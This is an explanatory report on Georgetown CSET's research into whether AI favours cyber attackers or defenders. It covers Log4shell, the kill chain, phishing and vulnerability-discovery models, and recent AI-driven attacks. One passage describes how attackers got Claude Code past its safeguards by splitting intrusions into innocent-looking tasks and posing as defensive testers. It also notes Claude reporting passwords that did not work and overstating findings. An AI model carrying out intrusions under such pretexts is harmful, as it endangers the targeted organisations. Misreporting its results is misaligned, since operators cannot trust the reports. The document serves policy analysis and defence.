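# Georgetown CSET on whether AI helps cyber attackers or defenders

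## The question CSET asked and the reports that answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help people break into computer systems or protect them. Since 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has studied which side stands to gain more. In the summary of its 2025 brief, CSET explains that attackers and defenders have too many different goals, and too many ways of reaching them, for AI to favor one side across the board. Its researchers are more willing to judge particular technologies. For example, software that gets security fixes installed sooner looks better for defenders than software that writes the fixes sooner.

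CSET opened in January 2019 within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. It studies how new technologies affect security, mainly for policymakers. According to CSET's *CyberAI* page, its CyberAI project covers the use of AI in cyber operations, the ways AI systems can fail, disinformation, and competition between states.

CSET began studying the subject with a grant from the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation. In May 2020 Ben Buchanan, who then directed the project, published a list of questions. One of the main questions, as CSET quotes him, was how far machine learning would "reshape or supercharge" the kill chain, the steps an attacker takes from choosing a target to achieving the goal. Machine learning is software that learns patterns from data or from trial and error. CSET's early reports use the term for most of what people now call AI. Buchanan already saw reasons to think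 ordinary automation served attackers well enough.

Four main reports followed. *Automating Cyber Attacks* (Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues, 2020) covers attackers. In *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2021), Musser and Garriott covered defenders and, according to CSET's summary, expected incremental gains for them unless further breakthroughs came. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) presents mathematical models of phishing (sending deceptive messages to trick people into letting an attacker in), the search for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can use), and the race to fix those flaws before someone exploits them. A companion paper with the same title (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) contains the full derivations. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) is a short brief that collects arguments about the offense-defense balance,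 or how far conditions favor attackers over defenders, and examines how AI would affect each argument. It draws on Lohn's much longer *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025).

| Report | Date | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues, *Automating Cyber Attacks* | November 2020 | Follows the steps of an attack, with past cases, and asks what machine learning could add | Existing automation already meets many attackers' needs; the advantage goes to whoever has the resources and skill to use machine learning best |
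| Musser and Garriott, *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* | June 2021 | Reviews the academic literature, using a four-stage model of defensive work | Machine learning favors neither side overall, but may make some strategies more attractive |
| Lohn and Jackson, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* | August 2022 | Simple equations with inputs from earlier studies | Faster installation of fixes helps defenders most; tools that never run out of new flaws to find may do harm |
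| Lohn, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* | May 2025 | Takes existing arguments for each side's advantage and considers how AI would change them | No single answer; defenders could gain more if AI does their work reliably and they keep pace with new flaws |

The four reports are not independent findings, because Musser helped write the first two and Lohn the last two. Only the 2022 report produces numbers, and Lohn and Jackson expect it to be useful mainly because it makes people state their assumptions. In December 2025, after that year's brief, Lohn argued in an op-ed, *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity*, that adaptive attackers working at large scale could break down defense in depth, the practice of protecting a system with several layers of defense.

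### Log4shell and the basic terms

Lohn and Jackson use the 2021 Log4j vulnerability as their example of a race between attackers and defenders, and the case involves most of the issues the reports discuss. Log4j is free software that records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. In 2013 the volunteers accepted an outside contributor's feature that let Log4j look things up on other servers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the report of a US government inquiry, traces the vulnerability to that feature.

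The feature contained a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. Security researchers called this one Log4shell. An attacker who got specially formatted text into a log could make Log4j fetch code from a server they controlled and run it. Getting the text into a log was easy because programs routinely log text that strangers send them, such as the description of a visitor's web browser, as Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues explain in *The Race to the Vulnerable* (2022). Code that uses a vulnerability is called an exploit.

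On November 24, 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the flaw to Apache by email. Apache's developers were reviewing a fix, or patch, by November 29, and they added it to Log4j's public source code on December 5. Lohn and Jackson write that Apache had a patch ready when it announced the flaw on December 9. The Cyber Safety Review Board gives a different order of events. On December 9, a Chinese security company, BoundaryX, posted about the flaw on the messaging service WeChat, with a partly blacked-out picture of a working exploit. Apache then brought its release forward and put out the official upgrade on December 10. Apache therefore had about two weeks to work on the flaw before it became public, but the people running Log4j had no time to install the upgrade before then.

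The Board thought it reasonable to suppose, but could not verify, that BoundaryX or someone connected with it had learned of the flaw from a test version of the fix that Apache posted on December 6. If so, the case fits a mechanism that Lohn and Jackson describe in general terms, in which attackers compare the patched code with the old code to work out what was wrong.

Writing the fix (patch development) took Apache eleven days. Installing it (patch deployment, or patch adoption) went far more slowly. Organizations first had to find Log4j, because no list existed of the programs that contained it. One US federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. Upgrades can also break working systems, so organizations had to weigh the risk of each installation. By December 28, researchers had reported three more flaws in the same version of Log4j, each of which required another upgrade.

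An exposed system is a machine that still lacks the patch when a working exploit exists. Attackers began looking for these systems immediately. Five days after the disclosure, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second. Hiesgen and colleagues monitored blocks of internet addresses that host no services, where most traffic comes from people scanning for targets. Their American site recorded more than 40,000 Log4Shell probes a day on December 19 and 20, and 2,000 or fewer a day by January. Scanners they could identify as harmless, such as security firms, lost interest after the first weeks, while malicious ones kept scanning.

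Lohn and Jackson report that many vulnerable systems were still on the internet four months after the disclosure, and the Cyber Safety Review Board expected some to remain for a decade or longer. Yet the damage was less than many experts had predicted. When the Board published its review in July 2022, it knew of no significant Log4j attack on critical infrastructure, although it also found that no one collects authoritative figures on exploitation. This matters for reading the 2022 models because they calculate how many systems are exposed, and far fewer systems seem to have been harmed by Log4shell than were exposed to it.

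Phishing, unlike Log4shell, depends on a mistake by someone inside the target. An attacker sends the same deceptive message to many people and hopes that a few will respond. In spearphishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person. Buchanan and colleagues describe an email that seems to come from human resources, with a document about confidential salaries, followed immediately by a second email telling the recipient not to open the first. Such tailoring takes human effort, but states have already done it in bulk. In 2016, Russian military intelligence sent more than 9,000 spearphishing links in its operation against the Democratic National Committee and the chair of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign.

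### The six steps of an attack

Getting in is only part of the job. Researchers at the defense company Lockheed Martin set out the kill chain in 2010 as a checklist of everything an attacker has to do, and Buchanan and colleagues use a version with six steps:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker picks a target and gathers information about its people and machines, often with automatic scanners that probe a network.
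2. Weaponization: the attacker finds a vulnerability and joins an exploit for it to malicious code. One aid here is fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the code onto the target by email, USB drive, infected website or a supplier's software. The NotPetya attack of 2017 first spread through the update function of a tax program in wide use in Ukraine.
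4. Command and control: the attacker opens a channel for sending orders to the planted code. The Conficker worm of 2008 generated 250 possible new channels every day, so defenders had a hard time blocking them.
5. Pivoting: the attacker uses the first machine to gain wider permissions and reach other machines.
6. Actions on objective: the attacker does what the operation was for, most often copying files, sometimes extortion or sabotage.

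Each step gives defenders a chance to stop the attack. Buchanan and colleagues admit that the scheme is oversimplified, because real attackers skip or merge steps. The Morris Worm, an early self-spreading program, had no command and control. That made it faster, but its author could not control it, and it disabled more than 2,000 computers in 15 hours. With Log4shell, a single web request could both search for a vulnerable server and deliver the exploit.

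The chain is still useful for thinking about AI, because a gain at one step may not speed up the whole attack. For example, Chinese hackers who wanted the plans of the C-17, an American cargo aircraft, had already broken into the networks that held them, so better phishing emails would no longer have helped. They could not copy everything without raising suspicion, and they did not know which files mattered. They hired an aviation expert in Canada, who went through lists of thousands of file names by hand.

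### What the offense-defense balance can measure

The idea of an offense-defense balance comes from the study of war between states. Lohn writes in his longer paper that the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed it in 1978 as a way to assess how likely conflict is. The more a technology favors attackers over defenders, the more reason each side has to attack. A military rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's force, which would mean that defenders usually have the advantage. People commonly believe that attackers have the advantage in hacking, though Lohn finds no consensus among scholars.

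Readiness to attack was the original measure, and writers on cybersecurity have added others. Some compare costs and treat defenders' spending outpacing attackers' as a sign of offensive advantage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that lag behind in security, also defines the balance by comparative investment in attack and defense. But the cost of attacking is hard to determine, and Lohn reports estimates for offensive operations that vary by a factor of a million.

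Damage is another possible measure, and the answer again depends on what one counts. Hacking has caused substantial financial losses, but its military effects have been more modest; Russia has relied mostly on conventional force in its invasion of Ukraine. Coercion can change independently of both, because a small country can gain influence by threatening the many digital targets of a much stronger one, even if it never carries out the threat. Lohn even counts the inconvenience that strong offense causes, such as having to remember thirty passwords.

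Lohn's brief gives an example in which these measures favor different sides. Suppose AI makes all cyber work much cheaper. Defenders currently spend far more than attackers, so they save more, and the change favors defense when measured by cost. But attackers can use the lower prices to attack more often, so the change favors offense when measured by readiness to attack. Now suppose the additional attacks steal more data but disable fewer critical systems, or disable them for less time. Then the damage measure favors offense for a company guarding customer records and defense for a hospital trying to stay open.

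The sums involved suggest that cost alone is a poor guide to whether AI helps attackers or defenders. Lohn puts spending on defense in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year and losses from attacks in the trillions. If those figures were $200 billion and $2 trillion, halving the price of all cyber work would save defenders $100 billion, but a 5 percent rise in losses would cancel the saving. Defenders could spend the savings on more protection, but the result would then depend on whether that protection stops more attacks than the lower prices cause.

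The answer also depends on who is attacking. Lohn separates nation-states, criminals, terrorists, politically motivated hackers, thrill seekers and insiders, and expects AI to affect them differently. Judging the overall balance across all kinds of attack would require a common scale for stolen secrets, ransom payments and power cuts. Lohn thinks a single definition of the balance is "probably not feasible or even desirable" and asks instead which way AI will shift things from where they stand now. He collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage, nine for a defensive one and 48 more about the character of cyber conflict, then drew from them 44 effects he expects AI to have. This approach is sensible, but it makes the overall answer hard to test, because "no single answer" is compatible with almost any course of events. The claims about particular technologies are easier to check. For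 instance, someone could measure whether faster patch deployment reduces the number of exposed systems.

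## The 2020 and 2021 reports: no general advantage for either side

### Why attackers in 2020 had little need of machine learning

Buchanan and colleagues assume that attackers are mostly rational and will adopt machine learning only where it is simpler, cheaper or more effective than their existing methods. In 2020, those methods already worked well. NotPetya, for example, spread between machines using a common password-stealing tool and a known vulnerability, and it caused billions of dollars in damage before most IT departments realized they were under attack. A state that wanted to repeat that destruction would gain little from a more complicated version that could learn.

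The attacks on Ukraine's power grid support the same conclusion. In 2015, Russian attackers took over the control computers and clicked through the controls by hand, with a separate operator for each substation. A year later they had CRASHOVERRIDE, a program that could find the circuit breakers and switch them automatically. This large step in automation came from ordinary programming, in which people write the rules in advance.

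Buchanan and colleagues also expected three problems to limit machine learning even where it could help: its need for data, its vulnerability to manipulation, and a shortage of people who could build it.

The data problem is circular. Software that hides stolen files among a company's normal network traffic has to learn what that traffic looks like, and an attacker can usually get records of that traffic only by breaking in. By then the attacker often has enough access to do without the software. The problem is much smaller for defenders because they already hold the records for their own networks. The argument is strongest for systems that have to learn about one particular target and weaker for tasks like password guessing, where an attacker can train a program on passwords stolen from other companies.

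An opponent can manipulate either side's AI systems by corrupting the data they learn from or by feeding the finished systems inputs designed to make them fail. As for expertise, people who understood machine learning were rarer than skilled hackers, and people who understood both machine learning and hacking were rarer still. Technology companies were also paying very well for the same researchers.

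Even a tool that works may not favor one side. Buchanan and colleagues give the example of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which predicts which known vulnerabilities attackers will use. Defenders had usually ranked vulnerabilities with an older scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which measures how severe each one is. According to Buchanan and colleagues, EPSS let defenders reach the same level of security while fixing 76 percent fewer vulnerabilities. But attackers can also read the scores and pick a damaging vulnerability that EPSS rates as low risk, knowing that defenders will probably leave it for later. The benefit to defenders could therefore shrink as attackers adapt, since the predictions are based on what attackers did before EPSS existed.

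This is why Buchanan and colleagues called the question of whether machine learning will benefit attackers or defenders "almost certainly far too broad to be useful." They reasoned that if the advantage goes to whoever uses the tools best, powerful states have the most to gain, because they can afford the data, computers and staff. Such states would become both harder to attack and better at attacking.

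They made one large exception for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error towards a reward. Researchers had been studying since at least 2005 how such a system might choose its own route through a network. The experiments were small, and the computing cost grew quickly with the number of machines and exploits. Training also needed a realistic simulation of the target, which could bring back the data problem. But less than two years before a computer beat the best human players of the board game Go, experts had predicted that such a victory was a decade away. Buchanan and colleagues therefore thought it unwise to rule out a usable system for attackers within a few years.

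### What the 2021 report expected for defenders

Musser and Garriott examined cyber defense and divided it into four stages. Prevention means finding and fixing weaknesses before an attack. Detection means noticing an attack. Response and recovery means removing the attacker and restoring the systems. Active defense covers efforts to mislead, study or identify attackers.

They then asked what would make machine learning "transformative", which depends on the comparison. A counterfactual standard compares today's security with what it would be without machine learning. Machine learning does very well by this standard, because in some industries the number of daily events that might signal an attack had grown from hundreds to millions, too many for people to sort through. By a historical standard, machine learning is transformative if defenders have fewer threats to deal with than in the past,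 or work in a substantially different way. Musser and Garriott saw no transformation by this standard, because the number of attacks had grown along with the tools.

Much of their evidence is about detection, where machine learning was already in use by the early 2000s, in spam filters. A 2018 review of several dozen experiments found that deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI progress, was not reliably better than decades-old methods at recognizing known kinds of attack. At the other stages, the more ambitious ideas had worked mostly in simulations. Studies that used reinforcement learning to probe networks for weaknesses typically simulated around ten machines.

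Defenders have an advantage in data, since they can record far more about their own networks than an outsider can. Musser and Garriott weigh this against the attacker's advantage of having to succeed only once, while a defense has to work all the time. That describes getting into a network fairly well, but it fits a whole attack less well. If defenders had an even chance of stopping an intruder at each of the six steps of the kill chain, and the chances were independent, only one attack in 64 would reach its goal. The attacker's advantage therefore matters less if defenders are watching the later steps.

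Detection software can also create new weaknesses. The security company Cylance sold a product that used machine learning to recognize malicious files, but it apparently also blocked some legitimate video games. To fix this, Cylance added a second system that let a file through if it looked enough like an approved game. Security researchers then found that if they attached a short string of code from the game Rocket League to a malicious file, the product would miss it nearly 90 percent of the time. The weakness came from the second system, and the original detector seems to have worked reasonably well.

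Musser and Garriott thought decoys might change cybersecurity more than better detection would. A honeypot is a fake machine or account that attracts intruders, wastes their time and lets defenders watch them. Honeypots take a lot of work to set up and keep convincing, and the surveys they cite suggest that perhaps only 25 percent of organizations use them or similar tools, while more than 90 percent use antivirus software. Cheap, automatic honeypots could therefore give most organizations a defense they lack, whereas better antivirus software would improve one that nearly all of them have. Attackers who knew that honeypots were common would have to doubt what they found. Emmanuel Macron's campaign did something similar by hand before the 2017 French election. It planted forged emails among its real ones, and the Russian hackers who stole them could not easily tell which were real.

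In the closing pages of the 2021 report, Musser and Garriott expected text generation to favor attackers, who could use it to write personal and fluent spearphishing messages. Defenders could build chatbots to waste attackers' time, but only in response to attacks. Musser and Garriott expected attack detection and honeypots to favor defenders, since attackers have little need to detect their own attacks. In a footnote, they added that better detection helps defenders only if the new detectors are harder to fool than the old ones, and they were not sure of this.

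### How the forecasts held up

Both reports include caveats. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that their view might change if machine learning became "more accessible". Musser and Garriott expected no transformation "barring additional breakthroughs". Their example was a more efficient way to simulate complicated networks, which would let reinforcement learning handle harder tasks.

Machine learning became more accessible, but mainly through large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text and can then do many kinds of work. An attacker can rent one without collecting data or training anything. The breakthrough condition was also met, though not in the way Musser and Garriott described. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, explains that reinforcement learning alone still looked impractical for broad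 hacking skills. Developers got better results by starting with a language model, which can already use programming languages and interpret error messages, and training it further by trial and error. So the 2020 report was right to single out reinforcement learning but did not foresee that it would be combined with language models. Both reports discuss GPT-3, an early large language model, but mostly as a tool for writing deceptive text, and neither treats it as a precursor to systems that could operate hacking tools.

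Five years after the first report, the AI company Anthropic disclosed such a case. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

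The attackers built a framework that divided each operation into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind it. The human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

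The circular data problem hardly arose, because Claude could explore each network once it had access and needed no records from the target in advance. Manipulation mattered in a way the 2020 report had not emphasized, as the attackers manipulated their own tool to get past its safeguards. Claude was also unreliable. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

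This campaign is weak evidence about the expertise barrier, because a well-funded state group ran it. The group used mostly free testing tools, and its own contribution was connecting them to Claude, which still takes skill. In a later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined a broader population of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for the risk it posed with AI's help, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. An actor's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

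That fits the idea that attacks now require less expertise, though the score estimates danger and does not count successful attacks. Claude graded the users' skill, and Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Most of the accounts also used fairly traditional methods. About 69 percent used Claude to develop tools such as malicious software, and only 6.5 percent used it to move between machines inside a network.

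By late 2026 there were stronger cases of autonomy. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the hackers used a system that Google's researchers named exploit_agent. The system traded stealth for speed and left plenty of evidence. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, adds that one AI framework attacked flaws that already had patches, without human input. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), four of the first five AI-agent attacks confirmed by Switzerland succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure.

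Other attackers have automated less. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* describes an extortion attack in June 2026 in which an AI agent did much of the work but not every step. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, written for the security company Palo Alto Networks, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) followed several campaigns and found autonomous agents using standard hacking tools. Buchanan and colleagues were therefore right that old tools and known vulnerabilities would remain useful, but they did not expect that software would so soon be able to choose among those tools during an attack.

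The best available count comes from the website *AI Hacking Incidents*, which had collected 289 published reports of attacks from January 2023 to November 17, 2026. The AI ran the attack on its own in 25 of them, was partly autonomous in 67, and assisted a person in 197. Fully or partly autonomous attacks made up none of the 27 cases from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025, and 79 of the 177 (45 percent) from 2026. The count includes only attacks that people noticed and wrote about, and novelty attracts attention. The 25 fully autonomous cases are also hard to reconcile with Google's claim to have found the "first" fully automated attack in November 2026, so Google and the website presumably define such attacks differently.

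More autonomy has not yet produced an obvious surge in attacks overall. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that cyberattacks had not risen comparably by September. Attacks can become more autonomous without becoming more numerous if attackers are using AI to replace some of their old methods. On this evidence, the forecast that machine learning would not soon change how attackers work was wrong. The evidence does not refute the forecast that machine learning would give neither side a clear overall advantage, but that forecast is much harder to test.

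### Whether an overall verdict is useful

In September 2025 Withers gave the kind of overall verdict that CSET had avoided. He judged that AI had "on balance" helped defenders, because it let them respond at the speed of automated attacks and watch networks too large for people to monitor. He and CSET disagree partly because they use different standards. Musser and Garriott would agree that defenders are much better off than they would be without machine learning, but an overall verdict also has to subtract what attackers gained, which Withers does not measure. His evidence on newer AI systems is mixed even for defenders. Microsoft reported that its security assistant made professionals faster and more accurate, while a US government pilot study in 2024 found that AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools for finding vulnerabilities, and that the improvement was sometimes negligible.

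Withers names three developments that could turn the advantage around.

The cost of running AI could rise. If a thorough AI search of one system cost $1,000, an organization with 5,000 systems would pay $5 million to search them all, while an attacker could pay $1,000 to search one. The gap would be smaller where many organizations use the same software, since its maker could search once for all of them.

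AI could automate the whole kill chain. The most sophisticated attacks take months to prepare, which makes them hard to time with a military operation. Withers still called an "autonomous hacker" speculative in the same month that Anthropic detected the Chinese campaign. The cases from late 2026 bring such a hacker much closer, though an agent that leaves obvious traces falls far short of a state's most careful operations.

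AI could also remain unreliable, which attackers can tolerate more easily than defenders. In Anthropic's case, the attacker loses a little time on a failed login when Claude makes up a password. But patients may suffer if a defender's system wrongly flags a hospital computer as infected and disconnects it.

A year after Withers, Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached the opposite conclusion. Martin reports that Chismon argued defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow faster than automated defenses. The two views do not strictly contradict each other, because Withers was describing the record up to 2025 and warned that it might not last, while Chismon was mostly predicting. But conclusions that can reverse within a year or so are a weak basis for long-term policy.

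In *How Will AI Change Cyber Operations?*, an article for the national security site War on the Rocks, Jun (2024) would drop the question of which side AI helps overall. Jun was a CSET fellow, so her article develops the Center's position more than it provides an outside check. She argues that AI changes which targets attackers can exploit, and that policymakers should look for especially vulnerable targets in particular situations. If AI finds a flaw before a company releases its product, the company can fix it easily. If AI finds the same flaw in a product thousands of organizations already depend on, patching may take months or years, and attackers can use the delay. National rules also matter, because some governments are more likely than others to keep a flaw secret for their own hackers.

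This is better guidance for someone deciding what to protect. A hospital gains little from knowing that defenders are ahead on average if it cannot install its own patches. But the 2020 dismissal of the overall question looks too strong for decisions about AI models themselves. Buchanan and colleagues were mostly considering separate tools, and a government could in principle encourage one and restrict another. A general-purpose model can write a patch, an exploit and a phishing email, so anyone deciding whether to release it has to weigh these uses together.

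Developers can make that decision less all-or-nothing by controlling who gets access. Withers suggests letting the maintainers of critical software use a powerful model first, so that they can fix the flaws it finds before others can use the model. Anthropic does something similar for some uses of its models. Guru and colleagues say that it directs riskier work that could help either attackers or defenders through a verification program for defenders.

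## The 2022 models of phishing and vulnerability discovery

To make their assumptions explicit, Lohn and Jackson took existing models of past attacks and searches for flaws and changed the inputs to represent a possible advance in AI. They considered both the inputs and the equations too uncertain for precise forecasts. They published their code so that others could dispute the assumptions, and readers can use it to change the inputs and see which conclusions still hold.

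### Phishing

The attacker in the model wants to get into at least one account at an organization without alerting its defenders. Sending more messages raises the chance that someone clicks, but also the chance that someone reports one. Lohn and Jackson assume that a single report lets the defenders find every other message in the campaign, for example because the messages share a link or an attachment.

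Let p be the chance that a recipient clicks on a message, h the chance that a person reports it, and m the chance that software flags it. For N messages:

chance of undetected success = [1 − (1 − p)^N] × [(1 − h)(1 − m)]^N

The first bracket is the chance that at least one person clicks, and the second part is the chance that no person or software reports any of the messages.

For ordinary phishing without AI, Lohn and Jackson set the click rate at 3 percent. If the attacker sends 26 messages, there is a 55 percent chance of a click and a 52 percent chance of no report. Multiplying these gives a 28 percent chance of undetected success, the highest for any number of messages. At 100 messages, a click is almost certain, but the chance of undetected success falls to about 8 percent.

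The phishing model uses a click rate of 30 percent for AI-written emails. That rate comes from studies of carefully tailored emails, so it assumes that AI can write as well as a human spearphisher. The model also assumes that people would report such convincing messages less often. The last row of the table shows the results recalculated with a different reporting rate.

| Case | Click rate | Human report rate | Software alert rate | Best number of messages | Undetected success |
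|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI-written phishing | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| AI-written phishing, better detectors | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |
| AI-written phishing, report rate as printed in the brief | 30% | 1.5% | 1% | 8 | 77% |

The last row is included because the brief gives a human report rate of 1.5 percent for AI-written phishing, while the companion paper uses 0.5 percent. Only 0.5 percent produces the published 84 percent, so the brief's figure looks like a misprint. The discrepancy has little effect on the argument, since most of the increase from 28 percent comes from the higher click rate. The argument doesn't depend on the exact click rate either. With the companion paper's other inputs, a click rate of 15 percent still gives the attacker a 73 percent chance at 15 messages, and a click rate of 50 percent gives a 90 percent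 chance at six.

CSET's *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a one-page summary of the work, predicts only a limited increase in intrusions, even though the attacker's odds triple. The two are consistent because a person can easily write nine good emails. An attacker who badly wants to get into a particular bank or ministry can already write them without AI, so the target already faces something like the 84 percent case, and AI saves the attacker some time.

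By contrast, few attackers would spend an afternoon researching a small clinic's staff. Lohn and Jackson had GPT-3 write a plausible note from a food bank worker to a volunteer for less than half a cent. At that price, writing nine emails to each of 1,000 organizations would cost under $45, though collecting the personal details would cost extra. If every organization defended itself separately, the model would predict about 840 undetected break-ins. Musser and Garriott had already expected text generation to favor attackers. In the model, the organizations that attackers used to ignore have the most to lose.

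It also gives those organizations a reason to share warnings. If ten of them pass on every report immediately, the attacker has to get 90 messages through without a report. The chance of that is 26 percent, compared with 87 percent for nine messages to one organization.

Even if software flagged a quarter of all messages, AI-written messages would make the attacker about eight times as likely to succeed. The detectors would bring the odds of an attacker with AI back to 28 percent, but they would also catch ordinary phishing, so an attacker without AI would have at best about a 3.5 percent chance, with three messages. Lohn and Jackson warn that a 25 percent detection rate may be optimistic, given how much trouble software has had recognizing AI-written text.

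The assumption that one report exposes the whole campaign matters more than any of these inputs, and Lohn and Jackson admit that it "may not be true". They treat the messages as independent because an AI can write each one differently. But that variation also makes the messages harder to trace from a single report, especially if the attacker varies the links and sending addresses too.

If a report instead exposes only the message reported, the attacker needs just one message that someone clicks and nobody reports, and every additional message improves the odds. Even against the better detectors, an attacker who sent nine messages would succeed about 90 percent of the time. Real organizations presumably fall between the two extremes, depending on how much the messages have in common and how quickly the defenders act. The claim that attackers will hold back to avoid detection depends on the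 assumption that one report exposes the other messages too. The worry about neglected organizations does not depend on that assumption, and is more serious if the assumption is false.

### The search for vulnerabilities

The second model concerns a searcher, human or machine, looking for flaws in one piece of software. The easy flaws come first, so the rate of new finds declines:

R = C × t^(−α)

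R is the number of new vulnerabilities found per week, t is the number of weeks spent searching, and C sets the initial rate. The discovery exponent, α, sets how fast the rate declines. A searcher with only a few methods has a large α, because it soon runs out of flaws that those methods can find. Studies of simple fuzzing put α between 2 and 4. For bug-bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders who report flaws, α is about 0.4 for all participants combined.

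The total number of finds approaches a ceiling only if α is above 1. Adding up the weekly finds gives a total that depends on T^(1−α), where T is the length of the search. If α is above 1, the exponent is negative, so this term shrinks towards zero as the search continues. If α is below 1, the exponent is positive and the total keeps growing, although more and more slowly. At exactly 1, the total grows like a logarithm, which is slower still but has no ceiling.

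Lohn and Jackson estimated the fuzzer's C from an 18-day test of FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program. The test produced 400 distinct crashes. In the wider study, about one crash in eleven turned out to be a separate bug, which suggests 36 bugs in FFmpeg and a C of 85.5 if α is 3. This estimate is probably too high because it treats every bug as a vulnerability. The formula gives an infinite total if it starts from zero, so the count starts at the end of the first week. The fuzzer then finds 32 flaws in the second week, and its total levels off near 43. The bug-bounty hunters have a C of only 6, but they find about 107 flaws in a year and 426 in ten years.

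Lohn and Jackson then imagined two AI searchers. One has the hunters' α but works ten times faster. The other starts at the hunters' pace but has an α ten times smaller, so it keeps finding flaws that others miss. The totals below are recomputed from the equation.

| Searcher | α | Total after one year | Total after ten years | New finds per week by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer | 3 | 43 | 43 | Almost none |
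| Bug-bounty hunters | 0.4 | 107 | 426 | 0.5 |
| Ten times faster | 0.4 | 426 | 1,697 | 2.0 |
| More inventive | 0.04 | 278 | 2,531 | 4.7 |

In the table, the faster searcher does in one week what the hunters do in ten, so it also uses up the easy flaws ten times sooner. Its total stays ahead for 171 weeks, a little over three years, before the more inventive searcher overtakes it. "Ten times faster" could also mean multiplying C by ten without changing the decline, in which case the lead would last 2,212 weeks, or more than 42 years. The more inventive searcher eventually wins under either reading, but 42 years is longer than most software lasts.

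Based on this model, Lohn and Jackson advised developers of search tools to aim for speed and avoid creativity. A fast tool can clear out flaws before a product goes on sale, while a creative one keeps finding more for years afterwards, when customers are using the product and attackers can exploit them.

The first half of the argument holds up. In a ten-week test before release, the faster searcher would find about 158 flaws and the more inventive one 57. But a fast searcher runs out of flaws only if its α is above 1. The one in the table has an α of 0.4 and is still finding two flaws a week after ten years, four times as many as the hunters. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge in the brief that running such a searcher faster could create a constant flow of new vulnerabilities. Speed is therefore clearly harmless only for tools like fuzzers, where it mostly means finding the same 43 flaws sooner.

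The equation also counts a discovered flaw the same way whoever finds it, although defenders gain when the software's maker finds and fixes a flaw and lose when an attacker finds it first. Whether creative search does harm depends on how often separate searchers find the same flaws and how many of the flaws get fixed. If attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones, an inventive defender removes flaws that attackers would have used. If they rarely do, the defender can fix hundreds and still leave attackers with almost as many to use as before.

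### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 defenders got an AI model much closer to the inventive kind of searcher. Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not release the model generally, but gave access to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could search important software for flaws.

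One early find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, the program CSET's fuzzing figures came from. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw, so more speed would probably not have helped them much. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which makes the 2022 advice difficult to follow. A developer can decline to build a more creative fuzzer, but it is much harder to improve a model's programming without also making it better at finding flaws.

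The May progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. CSET's model follows one searcher who finds vulnerabilities at a declining rate. A better searcher starts a new curve, so the rate can jump even in software that an earlier AI has recently examined.

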